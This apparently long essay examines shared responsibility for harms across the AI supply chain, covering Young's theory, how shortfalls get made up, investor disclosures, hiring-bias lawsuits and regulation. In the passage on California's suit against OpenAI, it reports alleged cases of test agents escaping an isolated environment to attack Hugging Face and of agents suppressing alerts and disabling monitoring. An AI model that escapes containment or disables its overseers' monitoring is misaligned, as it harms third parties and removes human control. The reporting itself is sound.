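Young would have distrusted the whole table. In the 2005 article, she wrote that there was "no point" in seeking redress from contributors in proportion to their contributions, because it is often impossible to trace what each of them caused. She accepted that power helps to distinguish degrees of responsibility, but she never turned the degrees into numbers. In the 2003 lecture, she quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's complaint that people lack clear principles for dealing with such large processes. She agreed with his account of the problem but doubted that new principles were the solution, because she thought people first needed a different idea of what responsibility was.

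Her argument about tracing is an objection to only one column of the table. Accounts and contracts would show at least roughly who benefits and who is able to act. She makes a better argument in the lecture, where she cites the philosopher Henry Richardson's point that the future is unpredictable and people must be ready to change course. The monitor might find that the contractor keeps two sets of books, or that the real problem is a scoring method nobody had thought to test. In either case, a company that had paid its share and considered the matter closed would be of little use.

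David Miller (2008), writing about climate change, takes the opposite approach and looks for principles that distribute responsibility so that "each person or group knows what they have to do" to produce the collective result. Otherwise, he warns, people can excuse themselves by passing the responsibility to someone else.

The invented figures show how easily this could happen without anybody lying. Suppose each company sincerely adopts the rule that suits it best. The contractor, the fine-tuner and the employer choose ability to pay and offer $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000. The compute provider and the developer choose contribution and offer $10,000 and $35,000. The offers total $61,000, which leaves the monitor $39,000 short, although every company can cite a respectable principle for saying it has paid in full.

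Barry and Macdonald add that precise duties let people check whether others have complied and penalise those who have not. If the developer owes $41,700 by June, everyone can see whether it has paid. But a duty to make a reasonable effort would let it send two employees to a conference on responsible AI and claim to have complied.

Young has a partial answer to this. Following the philosopher Robert Goodin, she holds that people who follow the rules but fail to bring about a feasible outcome have not fulfilled their responsibility. By this standard, the conference would not count as fulfilling a responsibility unless the raters' situation improved. The standard works well when one company controls the outcome, but if five companies share control and nothing improves, the outcome does not show which of them did too little.

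Barry and Macdonald also discuss Gunther Teubner's "network share liability", which would avoid much of the tracing by extending market-share liability to a whole network, with each member paying according to its share. A court would have to decide what counts as a share. If it used revenue from the chain, the payments would be similar to those in the benefit column, and the cloud company would have good reason to object.

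The complaint about evasion seems stronger than Young's worry about false precision, at least for a reform with a known cost. The companies need a figure that none of them can reasonably reject, and a date for revising it. They do not have to prove that 41.7 is the correct share, just as friends can split a restaurant bill equally without proving who ate what. The discretion Young allows suits less predictable work, such as persuading other vendors to publish their results by age. Even there, each company could announce what it will try and when it will report back.

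### When one party refuses to pay

Suppose the companies agree to use the average of the three rules and the developer then refuses to pay. The other four companies' shares total $58,300, leaving a gap of $41,700. If they covered the gap in proportion to their shares, the compute provider's bill would rise from $27,300 to about $46,900, the employer's from $17,300 to $29,700, the fine-tuner's from $11,000 to $18,900 and the contractor's from $2,700 to $4,600.

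Before paying more, they should try to make the developer pay. Following Onora O'Neill and Caney, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a duty to get others to comply a second-order responsibility. It also describes a negative version, a duty not to undermine other people's efforts. The developer would violate the negative duty if it refused to pay and lobbied against the monitor.

If the pressure fails, the others face what philosophers call the problem of taking up the slack. *Taking up the slack?* (Miller, 2013) describes it as a situation where many agents could together prevent a harm and each knows its fair share, but some choose not to do theirs. Liam Murphy argues that the rest never have to do more than they would have to if everyone complied, even when children are drowning. Peter Singer holds that they must do more, because doing more prevents more suffering.

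Finley's *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023) defends a position between these two. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults could each easily save one. One adult does nothing, and the other just manages to save both. Murphy and Miller think any principle that requires the second rescue is unfair. Finley attributes the unfairness to the adult who did nothing, who wronged both the child he should have saved and the other adult. Finley concludes that those who comply must take up at least some of the slack, and that they have a legitimate complaint against those who left it. He deliberately doesn't say how much they must take up.

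L. J. Cohen worried that such a duty would encourage shirking, because people could expect more conscientious people to step in. Finley replies that "expect" can mean either "predict" or "require". The developer may correctly predict that the employer will pay more, but everyone can still require the developer to pay its own share, so its duty does not shrink. Finley concedes that this may not reduce the temptation to shirk. A practical remedy would be to treat the extra payment as a loan, which the employer could recover from the developer, as a defendant can under joint liability. This would fit the view of Anja Karnein, whom Finley cites, that the unfairness should count against shirkers when people decide what compensation they owe to those who stepped in.

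Two other proposals would reduce what the complying companies have to pay. Joe Horton argues that the unfairness counts for more as people take up more slack, so at some point they are allowed to stop. Michael Ridge would share the shortfall between the rescuers and the people who need rescuing. In the hiring chain, this might mean fewer inspections of the raters' working conditions. Finley objects that people who are owed help were never responsible for part of the cost, and someone else's refusal to pay doesn't make them responsible. He seems right, since it would be strange if the raters owed something because the developer refused to pay.

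Many of these arguments come from cases in which bystanders rescue strangers. The employer and the fine-tuner helped to cause the harm or gained from it, so they have less room to complain about taking on extra duties than a bystander would. In *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, Hohl and Roser (2011) make a similar argument about climate change. They accept that it is unfair when some countries must step in for others, but deny that this is a decisive objection, since dangerous climate change violates human rights.

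Finley's real example suggests why repayment or relief matters. After more than 300 migrants died off the island of Lampedusa in 2013, Italy began a naval search and rescue programme, which reportedly saved about 200,000 people in the year it operated. Italy found the cost too high to bear alone and asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU replaced the programme with one that critics say focused on border control instead of rescue. Those who take up the slack for others may eventually stop, so a reform that depends on them is fragile.

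### Reforms that need a minimum number

A shortfall is worse when a reform works only above a certain size. If the monitor can operate on any budget, the four companies' $58,300 pays for a little over half of the planned inspections. But if it needs at least $80,000 to open an office, their money achieves nothing unless they find another $21,700. The case for covering the difference is then unusually strong, because a modest extra payment also keeps the money they have already spent from being wasted. Schwenkenbecher's *Bridging The Emissions Gap* similarly argues that capable states ought to make up for some other states' failures, because a shortfall is likely to trigger irreversible and harmful effects once warming passes a threshold.

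Extra money can't replace every participant's contribution. The developer was supposed to supply only cash, so anyone could cover its share. But the monitor also needs the employer's results and the contractor's payroll. If the employer withholds its results, the other four could triple their payments and still not know how many applicants over fifty reach the recruiter.

Finley's antidote case has this form. A poisoned man needs two ingredients, each useless without the other. Smith has one and refuses to give it up because he likes its colour. Jones rushes over with the other and begs Smith to hand his over. The man dies, and only Smith is responsible. If neither had been willing to help, both would be responsible. Neither could have saved the man alone, but each should have been willing to help, and he would have lived if both had been.

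Many employers would face the same problem if they tried to pressure the fine-tuner. In the earlier example, 200 employers subscribe to the tool, and the fine-tuner needs at least 120 subscribers to stay in business. It can survive losing 80, so a threat to leave unless it publishes its results by age would endanger its business only if at least 81 employers joined. An employer that leaves on its own pays for a new tool and changes nothing, so it seems wrong to require each employer to leave regardless of what the others do.

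It would be equally wrong to say that they owe nothing until 80 others have moved, because they could all wait forever. Each could instead sign a pledge to leave if at least 80 others sign. Signing shows the willingness that Finley requires, and it requires almost no sacrifice until enough employers have joined, so refusing is hard to excuse. If only 60 sign, each of the other 140 can truthfully say that one more signature would have made no difference, but Smith and Jones could each say the same about their own help when neither was willing to give it.

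The 60 who signed can each leave only once, so they can make up this shortfall only by recruiting others. Their remaining duty is therefore second-order. An employer that signs the pledge but never mentions it to another employer has done less than Jones, who at least pleaded with Smith.

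## How much harm can be traced to a liable party?

The hiring chain would have less need for pledges and monitors if courts could make the right company pay for each harm. Young argues for going beyond liability largely on the grounds that courts often can't do this, because nobody can connect a particular act to a particular loss. No study seems to have directly measured how often this is true of AI. The closest evidence is what companies tell their investors and a few lawsuits that test how far up the chain a claim can go.

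### Harms that companies tell investors about

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company that expects lawsuits or fines over a harm therefore has a reason to mention it. A company that never mentions the harm may be silent because it doesn't expect anyone to make it pay.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents of harm involving AI between January 2016 and September 2026, drawn from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems. It sorts incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, filings from both before and after the event show whether a company had disclosed that type of risk.

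In 950 of these incidents, or half, no company involved mentioned the type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. In 845, a company mentioned it both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed both before and after. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet disclosed nothing of that type.

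Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which a system malfunctioned, made errors or came under attack. For harms to social systems, such as disinformation and the concentration of power, they did so for only 2%. The figures of Allmendinger and colleagues also show how the share of undisclosed harms changed:

| Kind of harm | Never disclosed, before 2024 | Never disclosed, since 2024 |
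|---|---|---|
| System failures | 46% | 19% |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, unsafe use and employment | 76% | 30% |
| Harms to social systems | 99% | 96% |

Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference depends on who can make a company pay. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, while damage to public debate rarely gives any individual a claim. Fraud fits this explanation. Companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of fraud incidents, even though one would expect investors to care about it. In most of these incidents, someone outside the company misused the system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the victims usually bear the loss.

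This is only indirect evidence of how much harm can be traced to a liable party, because a company can be liable for a harm it never mentions to investors. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before only 12 of its 72. These incidents included injuries to workers. An injured warehouse worker usually knows who to claim against, but one claim is too small to matter to Amazon's shareholders.

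Companies also mention harms for reasons other than liability. Disclosure rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases of a company beginning to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of a similar incident involving that company. Liability law did not change nearly as fast as the filings, so much of the increase probably reflects public attention to AI. The fall from 76% to 30% is therefore a poor measure of liability. The figures for social systems are more informative, because companies left those harms out of their filings while adding almost everything else.

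The 2% figure, however, depends on the number of risk categories. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%. A warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as a warning about damage to public information, which is rather generous to the companies.

Two AI models did most of the sorting. The main one agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents (Cohen's kappa of 0.92) and 100 passages from filings (0.89), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A more serious weakness is that private companies don't make these filings, so the study had to leave out OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

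Disclosure also varied with a company's role in the supply chain. Companies that only provided the system had disclosed the risk type before 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for those that both provided and deployed it and 24% for those that only deployed it. Deployers like the employer in the hiring example may expect their suppliers to take the blame, or they may cover AI under general warnings about defective products, as Allmendinger and colleagues suggest. A few companies also strongly affect the comparison. Tesla, which makes its own driver-assistance software, had disclosed the risk before 93% of its incidents.

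Two less prominent figures come closer to measuring traceability. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious use, 1,706 (45%) had no named company that provided or deployed the system. When the researchers also counted suppliers of components, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product, this added only 53 incidents. The count is low partly because it left out private developers, and probably also because people who report on AI incidents seldom learn whose model was inside the product.

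### How far up the chain courts have gone

A harm is easiest to trace when the same company developed and ran the AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking the platform for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had developed the models and was running the tests, so it can't blame a careless customer.

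The case is important mainly for the kind of claim it makes. Bonta alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The state can bring such a claim without a victim who can prove a personal loss, so it might suit harms to society that no individual can sue over. Bonta wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants (OpenAI's foundation and its company), the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but at that total, the ordered changes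 and the loss of profits would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

An OpenAI spokesman replied that California's suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That wouldn't excuse OpenAI if the allegations are true, but it is a good argument for a rule that binds the whole industry. The suit is only weeks old, and its allegations are unproven.

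*Garcia v. Character Technologies* included a claim against a company further upstream. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had previously worked on similar models. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed.

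Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker and for allegedly aiding the app's maker. Google objected that it had neither built nor managed the app. But a component maker can be liable under American product law if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a defective product, and Garcia had alleged that Google did. The companies agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was liable.

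The ruling may not help the rejected applicants much, because Google's alleged ties to the app were unusually close. The model developer in the hiring chain sells the same access to thousands of customers on standard terms and takes no part in designing what they build. The cloud company is even less involved in the product. Google had supplied Character Technologies with computing power, but that alone would probably not have kept it in the case.

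### A vendor, 15,000 applicants and no ages

*Mobley v. Workday* closely resembles the hiring example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection in less than an hour. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that the discrimination statutes did not cover it because it was only a software vendor.

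Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that customers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting applicants to Workday. At the hearing, the court had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this, so without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

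In that hypothetical case, the harm is perfectly traceable because the vendor knows exactly what it did. The applicants would lack a defendant only because lawyers had divided the parties into employers and everyone else. Lin closed the gap by applying two words already in the statutes, so some cases that look like the problem of many hands need only a judge willing to consider parties other than the employer.

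The age claims have since become a collective action, which lets people with similar claims sue together. Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 because Mobley had met what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. In the summer of 2026, she kept claims under California law in the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She also refused to allow an immediate appeal of her ruling that applicants can challenge practices that disadvantage older people, even unintentionally.

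Workday now argues that the applicants cannot trace their rejections to its software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to enable and configure them. It says there is no evidence that any of these features scored the great majority of the people who joined the case. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from Workday and others contained no ages. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

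Workday also argues that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks because most applications fail with or without software. The useful comparison is between the rates at which older and younger applicants get through, which requires knowing their ages. An expert could probably estimate many of the ages, since people often put a graduation year on their CVs (Mobley's is 1995). Reconstructing which applicants the features scored would be much harder if no log recorded it.

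### What companies record

*Accountability Capture*, by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, distinguishes between records from a system and records about it, and an investigator needs both. Records from the hiring tool would include each applicant's score, the pass mark and the version of the model that produced the score. Records about it would include the raters' instructions and the fine-tuner's test results.

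Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Most respondents (87%) said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and only 15% thought it was failing to record something that it should or would prefer to record. But the most common reason for recording, which 74% gave, was to monitor or improve the system's performance, and a log that helps an engineer fix a crash may be useless for counting results by age. Respondents were also describing their own organisations, whereas a claim may depend on matching one company's records with another's. Such matching would often be necessary, because 41% of the systems involved contractors or consultants in their design and 30% used general commercial products.

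Some records are also false. Almost a quarter of respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people changing information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Logs that staff can't edit would prevent this, but staff could still leave out inconvenient information.

AI agents create a further difficulty. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can confirm that an agent had permission to connect to a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose registering every agent to an identified person or company. Their prediction that courts will be overwhelmed without something like their design calls for caution, because they are promoting it. But the California complaint gives some support to the underlying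 worry. Record-keeping rules work only if a system cannot interfere with its own records, and Boone reports that Bonta notes OpenAI's own finding that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Keeping more records can also harm people who work in the supply chain. The contractor in Nairobi could log every rater's clicks to find the source of a bad batch of ratings, then use the log to cut the pay of slow workers. Keeping the instructions and the finished batches would usually be enough, because a fault that affects thousands of ratings is more likely to come from the instructions than from one rater.

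### From finding the cause to putting it right

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. In the hiring example, the employer could switch off the tool (recourse), reread the older applicants' CVs (repair), pay for lost wages (reparation), and count the results of any new tool by age (prevention). Each response has to be possible, and the parties who can carry it out have to agree to it or be forced to. Knowing the cause of the harm helps with all four responses but doesn't guarantee any of them.

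They show why with an invented case from medicine. A hospital uses software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software relies on patient records written partly by a program that turns doctors' speech into text. The program's maker releases an update that is better overall but gets some medical terms wrong when they are dictated by doctors with certain accents. The sepsis software then misjudges the danger to some patients, and several hospitals drop the company that makes it, even though that company hasn't changed its software.

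What happens next depends on which companies own which parts of the supply chain. If many small companies compete, the hospital can easily change its sepsis software, but the new product may read the same faulty notes. The cause is also hard to find, because no company can compare the old and new speech programs across the whole chain. A lawsuit is practical only if the companies know who else is involved.

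If one large firm owns every part, it can run that comparison and find the fault much faster. But it has little reason to admit the fault, and it can blame how the hospital set up the system. The hospital may also have to give up the whole package to drop one bad component. Hopkins and colleagues see some advantage in having one firm supply all the models while an independent company runs the patient records. That company could notice when a model's behaviour changes and warn the hospitals, if it had a reason to.

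Concentration in the AI supply chain may make the causes of harm easier to find while leaving customers with less power to demand a remedy. Hopkins and colleagues did no fieldwork and built their scenario by reasoning about incentives, but the reasoning is plausible. If it holds, a regulator that breaks up a large AI company should also require the resulting companies to log their updates and share the logs. Otherwise, some harms could become harder to trace than before.

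### Missing records and missing facts

Some harms are untraceable only because nobody kept the right records, while others would be untraceable even with complete records from every company. The 54-year-old woman's case may belong to the first group, even though the chance that the age gap kept her from the recruiter was only about 1.5%, because that figure comes from pass rates alone. If the employer had kept every score and the gap was exactly four points for every older applicant, a court could identify the roughly 15 people in every thousand whom the gap kept out, because they would be those who scored between 76 and 80.

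The gap probably varied from person to person, but records could help estimate that too. The fine-tuner could retrain the tool on fair ratings and score the old CVs again. Because training involves some randomness, it might do this ten times. An applicant who passed in eight of the ten runs would have good evidence that the unfair ratings kept her out, while one who passed only once would not. This would be possible only if the employer had kept the CVs, the fine-tuner its ratings and the developer its original model.

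Legislatures can require companies to keep records, and courts can presume that any missing records would have counted against the company. The EU's new product liability rules already include a similar presumption when a defendant fails to disclose evidence, but they don't cover discrimination claims. In a case like *Mobley*, if companies had to log which applicants a tool scored, and keep the applicants' ages where the law allows, much of what the parties now argue about could be calculated.

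No record could show whether the recruiter would have hired her, because the recruiter never had to decide. Courts can still put a value on the chance she lost, as some do in other kinds of cases. If she had been one of five equally good candidates for a job worth $60,000 more to her than her current one, her lost chance would be worth $12,000.

Harms to society are harder to deal with. If many hiring tools shared a model and each had a lawful age gap, complete records would show the combined effect but no one who had broken a rule. Disinformation has so many sources that it may be meaningless to ask how much each company harmed a particular voter. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to hold companies accountable for such harms, for instance through fines, which under the EU's AI Act can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. Like California's nuisance claim,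 this doesn't require finding an individual victim. But an authority can fine a company only for breaking a rule, so where everyone has followed the rules, someone has to change them first, which is the kind of political reform Young wanted.

The raters' low pay is already fairly easy to trace, since invoices and payslips show where the money went. But if the contractor broke no rule, better records would not give the raters a claim.

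## Which links can change what the chain does?

A court is unlikely to order the Nairobi contractor or its clients to pay the raters more, so any improvement depends on someone with the power to make it. A duty to reform the supply chain does little good if it falls on a company that can't change anything. Records of who depends on whom help identify the companies that can make changes, but cases in which a company tried to make them are often more informative.

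### Who depends on whom

Cen and colleagues mapped the AI supply chain outwards from 36 providers of large models, using a language model to extract relationships from the documents they found. They tried to check 50 of these relationships by hand. They found that 45 matched their sources completely and one had the wrong status, but they could not check the other four.

Google has the most links on this map, followed by the chip designer Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A second ranking places suppliers above the organisations they supply. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC comes first, although it has far fewer links than Google, and US government agencies and Uber are near the bottom. Neither ranking measures how hard a company would be to replace, although much of a supplier's power comes from this.

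To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' shares. Four equal companies have a share of 1/4 each, so their index is 4 × 1/16, or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same result, in this case four. The shares on the map are shares of reported links, not of sales:

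| Part of the network | Companies | Equivalent number of equal companies | Links held by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 51 | 80% |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 18 | 86% |
| Models | 1,204 | 28 | 85% |
| Data | 559 | 38 | 71% |

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but the trend is less clear than they suggest. The share of links held by the top tenth has grown since the end of 2023. The equivalent number of equal companies has also grown, which by the paper's own definition means that the links are more evenly spread. Both can grow when many new companies join a network.

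The map overrepresents companies that attract attention. The search began with model providers, so it found many links to them, and it could not find private contracts. The map may also miss the kind of power that matters most to the raters, because a small contractor with a single client would have hardly any links even though that client could practically set the contractor's wages.

A company can influence a supplier through ownership as well as trade. According to reports in the dataset, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI in June 2025 and acquired a 49% stake. Meta was already a customer, as were Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A shareholder of that size can usually get answers about working conditions that an ordinary customer can't.

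### A fairness requirement imposed upstream

If a few companies supply almost everyone, it seems efficient to impose requirements on them and let the benefits pass downstream. Hopkins and colleagues tested what happens to a fairness requirement when a model is trained further. They trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which water birds mostly appear against water. The background stands in for a protected characteristic such as age, because a fair classifier should judge the bird, not the background. They penalised the base models for unfairness to varying degrees, then trained each one further with a new set of penalties, producing more than 10,000 models in all.

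Hopkins and colleagues found that a fine-tuner could undo the requirement on the base model, but the stronger that requirement was, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness the fine-tuner could then achieve. The fairness measure used for the base model also affected these combinations more than the one used in fine-tuning. The researchers explain this with a mathematical model in which the fine-tuner can only reweight features that the base model has already learned. The fine-tuner can bring back a pattern that the developer suppressed, but the weights needed to do so make its other aims harder to achieve.

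Suppose a regulator required the model developer in the hiring chain to give older and younger people equal average scores. The fine-tuner could bring the age gap back, even unintentionally, by training the model on biased ratings. The fine-tuner might also want to meet a different standard, such as equal pass rates among qualified applicants, and the developer's restriction could make that harder. So a test of the base model can't replace a test of the finished tool. The experiment used small image models, so the effect could be quite different in size in a large language model. Hopkins and colleagues also stress that this is no reason to abandon upstream fairness, since a developer that ignores fairness limits its customers too.

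### How a weak rule can lower safety

The opposite approach is to regulate only the companies that adapt models for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can make products less safe. It extends an earlier model, *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), by adding a regulator to a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist (here called a fine-tuner).

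The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split their revenue. Next, the developer decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist can raise that level of safety but not lower it. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds *a*, the specialist adds *b*, and they split the revenue equally, the developer earns (*a* + *b*)/2 − *a*² and the specialist earns (*a* + *b*)/2 − *b*². Without a rule, each earns the most by adding 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5.

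Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver a safety of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the developer now knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist can add the whole 0.49 at a cost of about 0.240 and receive 0.245 in revenue, a small profit that is still better than earning nothing. The developer saves its own costs and earns more than before, while the product becomes slightly less safe.

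The same formulas give the results of other rules, with the revenue still split equally:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

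With an equal revenue split, any minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers the product's safety, by up to about a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 can't lower it. If the law required only the specialist to reach 1, the product would reach 1, but the developer would contribute only 0.29 and the specialist would make no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game with one specialist and costs of this form, some weak minimum on the specialist alone lowers safety, as long as both companies receive some of the revenue.

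Regulating both companies makes both of them richer in this example, but they need a law because neither can trust the other. If the developer voluntarily raised its contribution to 0.5, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25, and the developer would end up with 0.125. The rule commits both companies, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

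Another simulation had one developer and three specialists, and this time it included performance as well as safety. Regulating only the specialists lowered safety in two of the three markets. Regulating only the developer raised safety slightly in all three, and regulating everyone worked best.

The result depends on customers paying more for safer products. In the hiring chain, the employer pays for the tool and the applicants suffer from its faults, so fairness towards older people may earn the companies very little. If the developer already spends nothing on fairness, a weak rule for the fine-tuner cannot make it spend less. A developer with thousands of customers may also hesitate to neglect safety just because the problem will be fixed in one regulated market. The danger is greatest where the developer already does useful work voluntarily and the fine-tuners all face the same rule.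 The EU's AI Act avoids the simplest version of the mistake by giving duties to both the developer and the fine-tuner, although its heavier duties on bias in hiring fall on the fine-tuner.

### Cloud companies and chips

A compute provider can check who its customers are, limit how much capacity they use, and cut them off. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's content. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

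A provider can sometimes act on a complaint without reading its customers' files, but a customer with money can often find another provider. Withdrawing service works best when the few large providers do it together or a government requires them all to.

The United States is trying the second of these methods for a different purpose. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad without importing them. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

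That forecast suggests that control over computing power gives real leverage over developers. But the rule selects customers by nationality, not by how they treat applicants or data workers. A cloud company that used the same power over the hiring tool would have to stop the whole service, because it can't adjust a score or a pass mark. If it runs an online marketplace, it might do better to require sellers to provide results by age before they can list hiring tools there.

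Cloud companies may also have a financial interest in their customers. Cen and colleagues found reports of investment links between Microsoft and OpenAI in each of the 48 months they covered. In October 2025, OpenAI also committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft could hurt OpenAI by withdrawing those services, but it would also hurt itself, so the threat would not be very believable.

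### Developers and released weights

A developer that sells access through an API can set conditions in its terms of use, look for violations and close accounts. In January 2024, a political group supporting the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips hired the start-up Delphi to make a chatbot that imitated him. Delphi built it on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI's terms prohibited political campaigning and impersonation without consent. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and that Delphi then took the bot down.

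OpenAI did not need to deal with the political group, because it could act on the company between them. The model developer in the hiring chain could likewise require every customer that scores job applicants to publish results by age, and close the accounts of those that refuse. It would first have to find these customers, though, and a customer can get access to a model through another company. The dataset of Cen and colleagues includes a relationship between OpenAI and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which obtained access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. In such cases, the developer depends on the intermediary to enforce its terms.

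The developer loses most of these controls if it releases the model's weights (its trained parameters). Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't see what they do with it. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use. Meta said this was unauthorised, since its terms prohibited military use, but it could not recall copies that had already been downloaded.

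Released weights also protect people downstream. The fine-tuner has a fixed copy, so the developer could not shut it down or raise the price of access, and outside researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission. Whether these protections matter more than the developer's loss of control depends largely on the harm. The fine-tuner or the employer can measure and correct an age gap without the developer, so the loss of control is less worrying there than for a model that helps people make weapons.

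A developer that releases a model's weights keeps its power as a buyer. It can still choose its rating contractors, pay them more and inspect their offices.

### Fine-tuners and deployers

A fine-tuner can reverse a developer's choice. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity published a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Its staff had identified about 300 such subjects and collected around 40,000 prompts for the training. Perplexity could do this because DeepSeek had released the model's weights. A less scrupulous company could also use released weights to remove protections against abuse.

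The fine-tuner in the hiring chain writes the raters' instructions and decides which ratings to use. It could have a second group of raters check whether the first undervalued long careers, then retrain the tool. It also chooses the contractor, so it could ask for payslips before placing an order. But it has little money, and it can lose access to the model if the developer objects to what it does.

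A deployer usually can't alter a model, but it can see what happens to people and stop using the system. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a commercial sepsis-warning system because it was raising too many false alarms after the pandemic changed the kinds of patients who came in. The hospital could do this without the agreement of any company upstream and without knowing how the model worked.

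Deployers in longer chains are less able to explain decisions. Suppose the employer must tell the 54-year-old woman why the tool rejected her. It can't examine the upstream models directly, so it combines its suppliers' explanations. Hopkins and colleagues prove that errors in such combined explanations can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. For example, if each extra link multiplied the error by 1.5, four extra links would make it about five times as large.

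In simulations with small, artificial models, explanations also got worse as chains got longer. People who followed these explanations had to change more about themselves to get a different result than people who received an explanation of the whole system. A rejected applicant might spend months on a course that barely affects her score. So a duty to explain can't rest on the employer alone. The suppliers must either explain their own parts much more accurately or let somebody test the whole chain.

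### Whom experts hold responsible

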